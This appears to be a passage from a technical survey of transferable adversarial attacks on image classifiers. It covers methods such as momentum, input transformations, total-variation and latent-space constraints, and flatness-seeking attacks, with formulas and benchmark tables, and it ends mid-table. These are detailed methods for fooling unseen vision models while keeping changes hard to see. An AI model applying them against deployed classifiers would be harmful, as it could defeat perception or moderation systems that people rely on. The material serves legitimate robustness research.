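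*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures the distance between different models' boundaries on handwritten digits and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used in malware research. For most pairs of models and directions, that distance was smaller than the distance from the original input to the first boundary. The paper concludes that a perturbation need be only slightly larger than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary in order to transfer. Strictly, the comparison implies only that doubling the minimum would usually be enough, on average. Even so, these boundaries matched far better than those in the linear example, where the second boundary is ten times as far away as the first.

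### Large changes, with and without transfer

The adversarial patch shows that removing a tight limit on perturbation size need not make transfer worse, as it should if the limit prevented overfitting. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a printable sticker that, placed beside another object, makes a classifier report a toaster. They let the pixels in the patch take any value and left the rest of the image unchanged.

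They optimised one patch over many photographs, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it couldn't depend on the details of a particular scene. For the transfer test, they trained it on four ImageNet classifiers together, and it still worked on a fifth. The linear example suggests how several surrogates help. If four models each have a private part, all orthogonal and equally long, averaging their weights leaves u unchanged but cuts the squared length of the private part from 9 to 9/4. The gain on an unseen model then rises from 0.32ε to 0.55ε.

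Brown and colleagues also suggested that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a picture that may contain several objects, and the patch acts as an extremely conspicuous example of one of them. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of training across many images or models, but it shows that an attack can transfer without a limit on pixel changes.

Other attacks with no pixel cap transfer badly. Unrestricted attacks change an image's colours, texture or artistic style, and aim for a picture that looks natural without staying numerically close to the original. In 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *STAR*, argued that these attacks overfit the surrogate just as size-limited ones do. They compared seven earlier methods, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five other convolutional networks as targets. The success rates are in per cent:

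| Attack | What it changes | Surrogate | Range over targets | Mean over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Colours, through one filter | 99 | 5–51 | 25 |
| ColorFool | Colours of image regions | 90 | 18–44 | 29 |
| cAdv | Colours | 96 | 21–56 | 41 |
| ACA | Content, through a generative model | 88 | 31–69 | 56 |
| DiffAttack | Content, through a diffusion model | 99 | 50–77 | 65 |
| NCF | Colours | 90 | 48–89 | 66 |
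| AdvST | Artistic style | 97 | 46–89 | 66 |

ACE attacks an image with a colour filter, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than an ordinary attack. This is a severe structural constraint, but the attack still fools its surrogate on 99% of images and Inception-v3 on only 5%. The constraint did not confine the attack to features that the two networks share.

These figures show a clear gap between surrogate and targets, but its cause is less certain. Luo and colleagues say that the attacks exploit the surrogate's "idiosyncratic visual preferences" and settle in narrow regions of its loss surface. Their evidence is that their own method, which combines style transfer with a search for flat regions, averages 94% success on the same five targets. They did not measure the loss surface itself. Their method also uses random resizing and momentum, and in the reported experiments it keeps the perturbation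 within 16/255, so it isn't unrestricted in the way its rivals are. The paper also gives two success rates for the method without its flat-region component, 71% in the text and 85% in the table.

Pei and colleagues got better transfer with a diffusion model. They altered its internal representation of the image, which then had to decode into a picture, and reported 100% transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Structural similarity to the original (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was 0.78, about the same as for the conventional attack that transferred 15.4% of the time at 8/255. Their full method also uses random transformations, momentum and several surrogates, so the improvement can't be attributed to the diffusion model alone.

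### Visibility at the same ε

Researchers usually limit ε to keep the change hard to see. Zhao and colleagues tested how well the standard limit of 16/255 does this and found that almost all of the 23 transfer attacks altered images more visibly than plain PGD did. They concluded that the attacks "sacrifice imperceptibility" for transfer.

They used five automatic measures. One is PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel change, from which one can recover the root-mean-square change, a kind of typical change per value. Another is LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, with lower scores for more similar images. For a selection of attacks from ResNet-50, the results at 16/255 were:

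| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 (%) | Typical change, out of 16 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 10.0 | 0.175 |
| DI (random resizing) | 99.0 | 10.2 | 0.176 |
| MI (momentum) | 85.7 | 14.6 | 0.290 |
| AA (matches another image's features) | 61.8 | 11.9 | 0.246 |
| CDA (trained generator) | 99.2 | 15.7 | 0.337 |

Attacks under the same limit can therefore produce perturbations of quite different sizes. The generator uses nearly all of the allowance, and PGD uses about five-eighths of it. Momentum attacks change the picture more, which may explain some of their extra visibility and transfer.

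Random resizing, by contrast, produces perturbations almost exactly as large as PGD's and with the same LPIPS score, yet they fool DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images instead of 79.6%. This gain must come mostly from the perturbations' pattern. AA's perturbations are more visible than PGD's but transfer less well to DenseNet-121, so more visible perturbations don't reliably transfer better.

DI does look worse than PGD on one of the five measures, FID, which uses features from an Inception network to compare the overall statistics of two sets of images. The score nearly doubles, from 33.8 for PGD to 66.1 for DI. This gap may reflect how the images affect networks more than how they look to people. An attack that disturbs features common to many classifiers would probably disturb Inception's features too, and Inception-v3 was one of the targets.

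Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs. The students rated the generator-based attacks lowest for visual quality. All ten knew about adversarial examples, which probably made them better than most people at spotting the patterns.

### Visibility at the same success rate

Dai and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a single value of ε. A weak attack can produce clean-looking images at 16/255 because it has had little success. They argue for comparing how visible attacks are at the same success rate.

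The experiment ran each attack at perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against image quality, which gives a curve for each attack. One attack dominates another if its perturbations are less visible at equal success, or if it is more successful at equal visibility. The best available combinations of success and image quality form a Pareto frontier.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε set to 16/255, PGD had an average success rate of 32.0% and an LPIPS score of 0.155. OPS, a much stronger attack that samples the neighbourhood of the image at each step, had 96.1% and 0.293, which makes it more conspicuous by that measure at this limit. But the stronger attacks in the sweep needed a much smaller ε to reach 32%, and at that success rate they scored better than PGD on the reported quality measures.

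These averages include the surrogate, so two attacks with the same plotted average may transfer differently. If PGD fooled the surrogate on every image, its 32.0% average corresponds to only about 22% on the seven targets. This shouldn't overturn the comparison at that point, because no other attack can exceed 100% on the surrogate, so any attack with the same average must do at least as well as PGD on the targets. The effect is harder to judge elsewhere on the curves, where both attacks may sometimes fail on the surrogate.

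The tables from Zhao and colleagues support Dai and colleagues in a comparison that leaves out the surrogate. DI at 8/255 fooled DenseNet-121 on 91.6% of images, with an LPIPS score of 0.062, while PGD at 16/255 fooled it on 79.6%, with an LPIPS score of 0.175. DI at the smaller limit also fooled VGG-19 and Inception-v3 more often, and was only half a percentage point behind on ViT. The FID scores were about equal, at 35.8 for DI and 33.8 for PGD.

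The argument probably doesn't extend to every strong attack. Dai and colleagues varied ε for gradient-based methods, and the generators in the earlier evaluation behaved differently. At 16/255, CDA fooled ViT on 82.1% of images and DI on 36.9%. At 8/255, CDA did worse than DI on all four targets and was also more visible, with an LPIPS score of 0.103. An attack that is strong at one limit can therefore be well inside the frontier at another.

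### Penalising the largest pixel change

Dai and colleagues then tried to make existing attacks less visible without lowering ε. To discourage pixel values from reaching the limit, they added a penalty on the largest change:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖∞ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the largest change enters the formula directly, which makes it awkward to optimise, so they use the identity

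λ‖δ‖∞ = max δ·z over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ

Here z is a second list with one entry per pixel value, and the absolute values of its entries may sum to at most λ. δ·z is greatest when the entry for the largest pixel change holds the whole total. The algorithm alternates between updating the image and updating z. It first moves the image in the original attack's direction, minus a correction given by z, and clips the result to the usual limits. It then increases the correction where the perturbation is large and shrinks the whole list to keep its total within λ, which reduces small entries to zero first. The correction therefore acts mainly on pixel values whose change is near the limit.

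The penalty reduced the momentum attack's LPIPS at 16/255 from 0.289 to 0.198, while average success rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. Across seven attacks, LPIPS fell by 17% on average. Six of them became slightly more successful, while the success rate of the seventh, OPS, fell from 96.1% to 95.7%.

The largest change usually stayed at ε, even though the formula penalises it. Dai and colleagues think that fewer pixel values reach the limit, and the PSNR figures fit this explanation. Judging by PSNR, the typical change for the momentum attack fell from about 11.5 to 8.6 on the 0–255 scale. Zhang and colleagues had found that longer perturbations tend to transfer better, but here the perturbation became about a quarter shorter and the attack succeeded at least as often.

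The penalty also did better than lowering the momentum attack's ε, at comparable visibility. The choice of norm mattered less for success. According to the text, the L∞ penalty had the highest success rate, but the table lists 44.6% for an L2 penalty and 44.2% for L∞. The L∞ penalty did score better on most image-quality measures.

*Adversarial Example Soups* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improved both properties more simply, by averaging ten adversarial versions of the same picture left over from tuning an attack or repeating it. Transfer rose by up to 13%, and the perturbations became less noticeable because differences between runs partly cancelled out. The average of images within the L∞ limit is also within it. But all ten versions come from the same surrogate, so any pattern that attacking this model produces in every run survives the averaging.

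Most of this evidence on visibility comes from formulas, and Dai and colleagues say that studies with human subjects are the natural next step. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted attacks with human judges, compares how noticeable images were with how many models they fooled. The two were related for some attacks, but for the others, more noticeable images didn't consistently fool more models. The comparison was between images made by the same attack, so it doesn't settle whether stronger attacks produce worse-looking images than weaker ones.

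## Regularising the image: momentum, random transformations and smoothness

Lowering ε mostly shrinks a perturbation without changing its pattern. Regularisers keep ε fixed and alter the pattern, by changing either the gradient the attack follows or the kinds of perturbation it can produce. Each is based on a guess about how the surrogate-specific parts of a perturbation differ from the parts that affect other models.

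### Momentum

With momentum, the guess is that surrogate-specific content fluctuates from step to step. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps a running total g of the gradients and moves the image in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total of gradients starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, stops steps with large gradients from dominating. The decay factor μ sets how quickly older gradients fade. At μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all the gradients so far count equally.

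Suppose that the normalised gradient at one pixel value is the sum of a steady 1 and a part that alternates between +3 and −3, so that it runs 4, −2, 4, −2 and so on. I-FGSM steps up and down in turn, and after ten steps it is back where it started. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 uses the sign of the running total instead. The alternating part cancels every two steps, so the totals are 4, 2, 6, 4, 8, 6 and so on, which are all positive. MI-FGSM therefore moves up at every step and, with ten steps of 1.6, reaches the limit of 16.

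Dong and colleagues think a steadier direction carries the image past the surrogate's own peaks, where I-FGSM gets stuck. Over 1,000 images, they found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum. This confirms that the direction is steadier, but not that the image escapes those peaks. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier steps make the perturbation longer. Both effects are present in the pixel example, and both probably matter. Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the penalty that Dai and colleagues added shortened momentum perturbations without making them less successful.

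Momentum can cancel only the parts of the gradient that change from step to step. A linear model's gradient is the same at every step, so momentum has no effect and every peculiarity of the surrogate stays in the perturbation. A real network's peculiarities may also stay the same from step to step, in which case momentum would not remove them.

Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2, and transfer peaked at about 1. With a factor of 2, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the tenth at the end of a ten-step attack, so the attack largely keeps moving in its first direction, much as FGSM does.

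In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised average success on the seven undefended targets from 19.6% to 34.3%. Success on the surrogate barely changed, rising from 99.6% to 99.9%.

Later versions of momentum improved transfer more. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them on images made on Inception-v3. All the iterated attacks fooled Inception-v3 every time, but their success rates on Inception-v4 were 20.3% without momentum, 44.5% with MI-FGSM and 72.7% with EMI-FGSM, the paper's own method. Both momentum attacks took ten steps, but EMI-FGSM needed eleven times as many gradient calculations because each step averages the gradient at eleven points along the previous step's gradient direction.

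### Averaging over transformed copies

A second group of methods changes the picture before the surrogate processes it. Gu and colleagues describe these attacks with a single formula:

maximise E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

T is a random transformation, such as a resize, and E_T is the average over its possible outcomes. At each step the attack draws one or more transformations and applies them to the current image. It then backpropagates through the network and the transformation to get a gradient for the untransformed pixels. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), for example, averages the loss over N copies of the image with locally stretched and shrunken regions, then updates the image with MI-FGSM.

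This is the model augmentation that Lin and colleagues described, in which each transformed copy stands in for another model. In the linear example, the surrogate's sensitivity was a shared part u plus a private part v. Suppose that the sensitivities for nine copies, one of them untransformed, all contain u but have mutually orthogonal private parts of equal length. Averaging the sensitivities cuts the squared length of the private part from 9 to 1. The gain on the target rises from 0.32ε to 0.71ε, while the gain on the surrogate falls from 3.16ε to 1.41ε.

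This depends on the transformations changing the private part but not the shared part. That is plausible for mild transformations, since any good classifier still has to recognise a dog after a small resize or shift. But a transformation could preserve a peculiarity of the surrogate, and averaging would not remove it.

DIM, the diverse inputs method, randomly resizes and pads the image. Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in half of the steps, enlarging a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels and padding it to 330. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels in different proportions each time, so a fine pattern that relies on exact alignment loses some of its effect, while an object's outline survives. DIM needs only one transformed copy of the image per step because momentum averages the gradients across steps.

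TIM, the translation-invariant method, averages gradients over small shifts of the picture without calculating a gradient for each one. If the gradient pattern stays in place when the picture moves by a few pixels, mapping each shifted picture's gradient back to the original position gives a shifted copy of the original gradient. Averaging these copies is the same as blurring the original gradient. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, a row of gradients that alternates between +1 and −1 becomes zero, while a row of +1s is unchanged.

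The blurring shortcut removes more than averaging over real shifts would. If a gradient pattern moves with the object, mapping it back returns it to its original place, so true averaging preserves it. Blurring weakens the same pattern if the pattern is fine enough.

Other methods change the picture in different ways. SIM averages over copies with their pixel values scaled down, so the copies are darker. Admix blends in a little of a picture from another category. DeCoWA warps the image elastically, and BSR cuts it into blocks, which it shuffles and rotates. The benchmark has these success rates, in per cent, for images made on ResNet-50:

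| Attack | Regulariser | Surrogate | Mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 99.6 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9 | 34.3 |
| TIM | Blurred gradient | 97.8 | 31.1 |
| SIM | Scaled pixel values | 100.0 | 48.5 |
| DIM | Resizing and padding | 98.7 | 50.9 |
| Admix | Mixing with other pictures | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| DeCoWA | Local warping | 92.6 | 81.8 |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0 | 84.5 |
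| OPS | Random operators and noise | 99.8 | 96.5 |

The transformation methods generally use momentum as well, so MI-FGSM is the right baseline for them. DIM calculates one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does, so its gain of almost 17 points requires very little extra computation.

### OPS and its computing cost

OPS combines random transformations with random noise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a form of model augmentation. In the benchmark, OPS fooled ViT, the hardest of the seven targets for most attacks, on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

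Each step of OPS starts with the gradient at the current image. OPS then draws several noise patterns from ranges of different sizes. It adds each pattern to the image, applies several random operators in turn and calculates a gradient for each result. The operators include common data augmentations, pixel scaling and DIM's resizing, and some are chains of these. OPS averages all the gradients and passes the average to MI-FGSM. Sampling nearby points may counteract what *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* calls the tendency to "over-specialize" to the surrogate's local gradients.

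Guo and colleagues also argue theoretically that sampling classifiers near the surrogate should work as a substitute for sampling the targets. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses on ordinary images. The surrogate and the targets all have low losses, so they are close together by this measure.

The argument is weak because this distance does not account for which images a model gets wrong or which pixels affect its output. Two networks with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if no adversarial image transfers between them. The case for OPS therefore rests on its results.

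With T steps, Nₑ noise patterns and Nₚ operators per pattern, OPS needs T(NₚNₑ + 1) gradient calculations. Guo and colleagues plotted settings ranging from one noise pattern with one operator to 30 patterns with 30 operators each. Over ten steps, these take 20 and 9,010 calculations, while plain momentum takes ten. They also compared the running time and memory of OPS with those of 18 earlier attacks and concluded that it was better in both success and computational efficiency.

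The benchmark does not give every attack the same number of gradient calculations, and its tables list no computing times. Its reviewers warn that many recent attacks succeed by using more gradients per step, and recommend that future papers report the computation used. They also think comparisons between different categories of attack may mislead, partly because many methods can be combined, and object to papers that test a new transformation only against gradient-based attacks. So transfer from one surrogate can rise from 34.3% to 96.5%, but the results don't show how much of that rise comes from a better choice of transformations and how much from extra computation.

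### Penalising sharp changes between pixels

Smoothness can also be imposed on the perturbation directly. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values:

TV(δ) = Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + Σ |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

where i and j are the row and column, and the sums cover every pair of vertical and horizontal neighbours. The attack then maximises L(f(x + δ), y) − λ·TV(δ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A patch of two by two pixels, with one value per pixel, has four such pairs. Here are four possible perturbations of it:

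| Top row | Bottom row | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 8 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 8 |
| 4, −4 | −4, 4 | 32 |

All four perturbations have a largest change of 4, so an L∞ limit either allows all of them or rules them all out. Total variation is zero for the uniform change and very high for the checkerboard. It is the same for changing one pixel as for changing the whole top row.

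Isolated changes are even less worthwhile inside a larger picture, where a pixel has four neighbours. Changing one pixel by t raises the loss by about |g|t, where g is its gradient, and adds 4λt to the penalty, so the change is worthwhile only if |g| is greater than 4λ. If a block of n by n pixels changes by the same amount, the penalty increases only along the block's outer edge. The average gradient then needs to exceed only 4λ/n, which for a ten-by-ten block is a tenth of what a single pixel needs.

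Whether this helps transfer depends on whether fine patterns are the ones specific to the surrogate. TIM's benchmark result is a partial test, since blurring the gradient also suppresses fine patterns. TIM's average success on the undefended targets was 31.1%, slightly below MI-FGSM's 34.3%, and the drop was largest on transformers. On Swin, for example, success fell from 28.1% to 19.0%.

Across the five defended systems, however, the blur raised average success from 31.5% to 37.7%. Most of the gain came from DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and cleans it with a diffusion model before classification. Success against DiffPure rose from 13.3% to 32.3%, probably because the cleaning removes fine patterns more thoroughly than broad ones. Smoothness therefore seems to help most when something filters the image before it reaches the classifier.

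TAP, an earlier attack, rewards perturbations that remain large after blurring, which has a similar effect to penalising total variation. It also pushes the surrogate's internal features away from their original values, so its overall success can't be credited to smoothness.

### Staying close to natural images

Some attacks use a generative model to limit which patterns they can produce. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a latent code of 4,096 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. The attack adjusts the code for 150 steps. At each step it decodes the picture, resizes and crops it in four random ways, and averages the surrogate's loss over the results. Each number in the code affects a whole region of the picture, so the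 attack can't easily change isolated pixels.

When images were made on ResNet-50, the latent attack averaged 88.7% success across eight other networks. The best rival, BFA, which targets the surrogate's internal features, averaged 82.2%. (The paper's own averages, 89.9% and 82.7%, include the surrogate.) BFA was slightly better on three of the four convolutional networks, but the latent attack was better on the fourth and on all four transformers. On ViT, the latent attack had 71.3% success and BFA had 49.5%.

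The comparison used unequal perturbation sizes. The latent attack penalises pixel changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them. Judging by PSNR, its typical change was about 20 on the 0–255 scale, more than a hard limit of 16 would allow, while BFA's was about 11.5. Some of the latent attack's change comes from the autoencoder, since encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it gives a typical change of about 13.

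With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack reached 98.4% on average. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has simpler and more generic features, but the typical change was also larger, at about 29. When they varied the nominal limit from 4/255 to 32/255, average success barely changed, which suggests that the penalty did little to constrain the attack.

Smoothing the changes to the latent code every ten steps, without the other additions, improved every measure of image quality but lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. The typical pixel change also fell from about 26 to 18, so the perturbation's smaller size, as well as its smoothness, may have reduced success. Adding random resizing and cropping to the smoothing raised success by about eight points. Without smoothing, they added only 1.3 points, since success was already close to 100%.

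*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, by Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), is based on the idea that natural images lie near a relatively simple surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Models learn from natural images, so their decision boundaries should agree best near that surface. Ordinary attacks move the image away from it, into regions where the surrogate's boundary is a poor guide to other models' boundaries.

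The attack counteracts the drift by passing each intermediate image through an "anchor" before calculating the loss. It also takes three preliminary steps on several variants of the surrogate to find a good starting perturbation. The experiments used 5,000 photographs, twelve targets and a perturbation limit of 0.03, about half the usual size. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, plain PGD had an average success rate of 15.2%. The anchor alone raised this to 20.2%, the starting perturbation alone to 20.0%, and both together to 28.6%.

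The default anchor is image resizing, so the main results support resizing at least as much as they support the theory about natural images. Liu and colleagues gained another four or five points with some anchors based on diffusion models, which need more computing. That fits the theory better, but a diffusion model also removes fine detail, which might explain the gain without a manifold.

### What regularisation costs the attacker

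The benchmark rules out a simple trade-off between success on the surrogate and transfer. The success rates of plain momentum and OPS differ by 0.1 percentage points on the surrogate and by about 62 points on the targets. Since both attacks succeed almost 100% of the time on the surrogate, any drawback of regularisation would have to appear in the surrogate's loss, the computing time or the image's appearance.

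Success rates can hide a weaker attack on the surrogate. In the linear example, averaging nine copies cut the surrogate's gain by more than half, but if a gain of 1ε is enough to change the answer, success is 100% both before and after. Liu and colleagues plotted the losses instead. PGD quickly raised the surrogate's loss, but the loss on the target, Inception-v3, soon levelled off. With more preliminary steps, their method kept the surrogate's loss "controlled" and raised the target's further. This comes closer to showing a real trade-off than the success rates do, though it comes from one method and one target.

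DeCoWA is the clearest case where success on the surrogate also falls. It fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.6% of images, less often than it fooled VGG-16 (98.7%), MobileNet-v2 (97.7%) or Inception-v3 (94.2%). The attack maximises the loss on warped copies, so testing the unwarped image on the surrogate is partly a test of transfer too.

This loss does not seem necessary for DeCoWA's transfer. BSR transferred slightly better and still fooled the surrogate on 99.0% of images. Ten steps were probably too few for DeCoWA. In the benchmark's targeted tests, which allow 300 steps, it succeeded on the surrogate every time, even though targeted attacks are harder.

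Targeted OPS lost more, producing the chosen label for only 84.4% of images on the surrogate and an average of 23.7% on the seven undefended targets. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, reached 100% and 77.6%, so heavy randomisation need not weaken a targeted attack. The OPS row also lists targeted success of 36% to 49% on four defended systems, where no other attack in that table exceeds 3%. Those four figures look more like untargeted rates and may be an error.

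On the same graphics card, the latent attack took 38 seconds per image, BFA took about two, and the fastest rival, a momentum method called GI-FGSM, took half a second. DIM shows that a regulariser can require little computation, but the highest transfer rates have so far come from methods that can use many more gradient calculations than plain momentum.

The effect on visibility is mixed. In the tests by Dai and colleagues at 16/255, OPS had almost the same LPIPS score as plain momentum, though their transfer differed greatly. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of the latent attack's images and 19.2% of GI-FGSM's. They judged 57.0% of the images from the diffusion-based DiffAttack to be original, but DiffAttack transferred less well than the latent attack from all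 three surrogates.

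## Flat and sharp loss surfaces around the image

The loss surface here is the loss as a function of the image's pixels, with the surrogate's weights fixed. Dong and colleagues thought that plain iterated attacks get stuck at peaks of the loss that other models do not share. Later work argued that the shape of the peak matters. Replacing the surrogate with another model shifts the surface, and even a slight shift sharply lowers the loss of an adversarial image on a narrow peak, but lowers it only a little on a broad plateau.

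The idea comes from training, where sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Even there, researchers dispute the benefits of flatness. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration that networks with sharp loss surfaces can still do well on test data, and experiments that found no strong correlation between flatness and test performance, particularly in large networks.

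### Two peaks and the same shift

Suppose the target's surface is a copy of the surrogate's, displaced by a small amount. The target's loss at the adversarial image then equals the surrogate's loss at a point some distance s away, which is approximately:

L(x_adv + s) ≈ L(x_adv) + g·s + ½ sᵀHs

As before, g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both now taken at the adversarial image. At the top of a peak, g is zero and sᵀHs is zero or negative in every direction. The drop in loss then depends only on the curvature, and a narrow peak has strongly negative curvature.

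A made-up example in one dimension shows the effect. Let t be the size of the perturbation, and let the surrogate's loss have two peaks:

narrow: L = 10 − 50(t − 2)²

broad: L = 8 − 2(t − 6)²

The second derivatives are −100 and −4. An ordinary attack that can reach both peaks chooses the narrow one, because it is higher. Now shift the whole surface by d and leave the image where it was:

| Shift d | Loss of the image on the narrow peak | Loss of the image on the broad peak |
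|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 7.98 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.92 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 7.68 |

If the target gives a wrong answer whenever the loss exceeds 5, a shift of 0.4 makes the first image fail but not the second. For shifts of up to 0.2, the narrow peak is still the better choice, so whether flatness helps depends on how different the models are.

The example assumes that the target has the same peaks in slightly different places, but it may have no peak there at all. It also assumes that the gradient is zero. An attack with a size limit often ends at the edge of the permitted region, where the loss may still be rising and only clipping stops the image from moving further. The g·s term then matters too, and for small shifts it outweighs the curvature.

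### RAP: attacking the attack

Qin and colleagues built this idea into an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP. For an untargeted attack, it solves a max-min problem:

maximise over δ the minimum over n of L(f(x + δ + n), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

The inner search looks for the small change n that most weakens the attack, and the outer search raises the loss at that point. In the one-dimensional example with εₙ = 0.4, the lowest loss is 2 near the narrow peak and 7.68 near the broad one, so RAP selects the broad peak.

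Each iteration starts with n at zero and takes eight steps of 2/255 that lower the loss. The attack then computes the gradient at the resulting point, uses it to update δ, and discards n. Each iteration therefore needs nine gradients instead of one. Qin and colleagues found that skipping the inner search for the first 100 iterations usually helped, perhaps because the attack is still weak on the surrogate then. A run of 400 iterations with this late start needs about 2,800 gradient calculations, seven times as many as the ordinary attack.

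Targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 are a hard test, since plain I-FGSM almost never succeeds on this pair. These are the success rates, in per cent, with the logit loss and 400 iterations:

| Base attack | Alone | With RAP | With late-start RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Random resizing | 1.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| Admix | 5.8 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Momentum, blurring and resizing | 10.9 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
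| The same three plus Admix | 50.8 | 57.1 | 64.1 |

RAP raised every success rate, but more than 97% of the attacks still failed when it was added to momentum alone. The gain also shrinks when the target is very different from the surrogate. Against the transformer ViT, the strongest combination in the table succeeded on 3.3% of images without RAP and 7.4% with the late-start version of RAP.

Part of RAP's benefit may be unrelated to flatness. In attacks on DenseNet-121 that used momentum, blurring and resizing, RAP raised targeted success from 45.5% to 78.3% with cross-entropy, but only from 74.9% to 78.2% with the logit loss. A likely reason is that RAP computes the gradient at a point where the surrogate is less confident in the chosen label, which avoids the trouble cross-entropy has once the surrogate is confident. This can't be the whole explanation, because on Inception-v3 RAP gained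 about 17 points with either loss.

### Penalising slope and curvature

A second method, PGN (for "penalising gradient norm"), avoids RAP's inner search. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, write its objective as

maximise L(x_adv) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖₂

where x′ is a random point near the adversarial image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the surface near the image is steep, the penalty is large.

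The gradient of the penalty is Hg/‖g‖, with g and H taken at x′. For a 224-by-224 colour image the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, so nobody computes it. A difference between two gradients is enough. Take a short step of length k downhill from x′ to a second point x″, and

Hg/‖g‖ ≈ (∇L(x′) − ∇L(x″)) / k

If the attack also evaluates its main loss at x′, the direction it follows becomes

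(1 − λ/k) ∇L(x′) + (λ/k) ∇L(x″)

So what began as a penalty on steepness ends up as a weighted average of two ordinary gradients.

Qiu and colleagues instead penalise the spread of the loss. Their attack, NCS, samples neighbours of the image and maximises their average loss minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the neighbours lie in a small cube, within ξ of the image in every pixel value, the standard deviation is about ξ‖g‖₂/√3, where g is the gradient of the loss, so penalising the spread is almost the same as penalising the slope. They prove that RAP and PGN are special cases of their objective under certain conditions, but say that the theoretical basis for linking flatness to transfer "remains under explored".

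In 2025, Long, Tian and colleagues proposed controlling curvature directly in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the total curvature over all perpendicular directions. Their method, NHTR, pushes the trace up towards zero. They first considered minimising the trace, but it is already negative at a peak, and making it more negative makes the peak sharper.

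They estimate curvature along a direction v from three values of the loss:

vᵀHv ≈ [L(x + hv) + L(x − hv) − 2L(x)] / h²

where h is a step length. Averaged over many random directions, this gives the trace. The attack uses only one direction, though, that of the gradient, on the grounds that curvature is high there. With the settings Long and colleagues chose, the objective becomes the average over random neighbours x′ of

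0.3 L(x′) + 0.35 L(x′ + hv) + 0.35 L(x′ − hv)

This is another weighted average, this time of the loss at three points. The method does less than its name suggests, because it accounts for curvature only along the gradient, which is one of 268,203 perpendicular directions for the 299-by-299 images in the experiments.

Long and colleagues compared the attacks on five undefended targets, with ten iterations for their own method. They also measured the average trace at the images made on Inception-v3, and the time needed for ten images:

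| Attack | Mean success from Inception-v3 (%) | Mean success from ResNet-101 (%) | Hessian trace | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 31.2 | 29.9 | not given | not given |
| RAP | 53.8 | 62.9 | −12.5 | 56 |
| PGN | 64.1 | 69.3 | −9.3 | 21 |
| NHTR | 69.7 | 78.8 | −5.2 | 33 |

The closer the trace was to zero, the better the attack transferred. The flatness explanation predicts this, but the evidence comes from three attacks that also differ in how many neighbours they sample and how many gradients they compute.

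### Flatness in the benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a comparison with attacks that have no explicit flatness term. GNP penalises the gradient norm at the adversarial image itself. VMI and GRA correct the gradient using gradients at random neighbours, and EMI is the enhanced momentum attack from the previous section. The success rates are in per cent, for images made on ResNet-50:

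| Attack | Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
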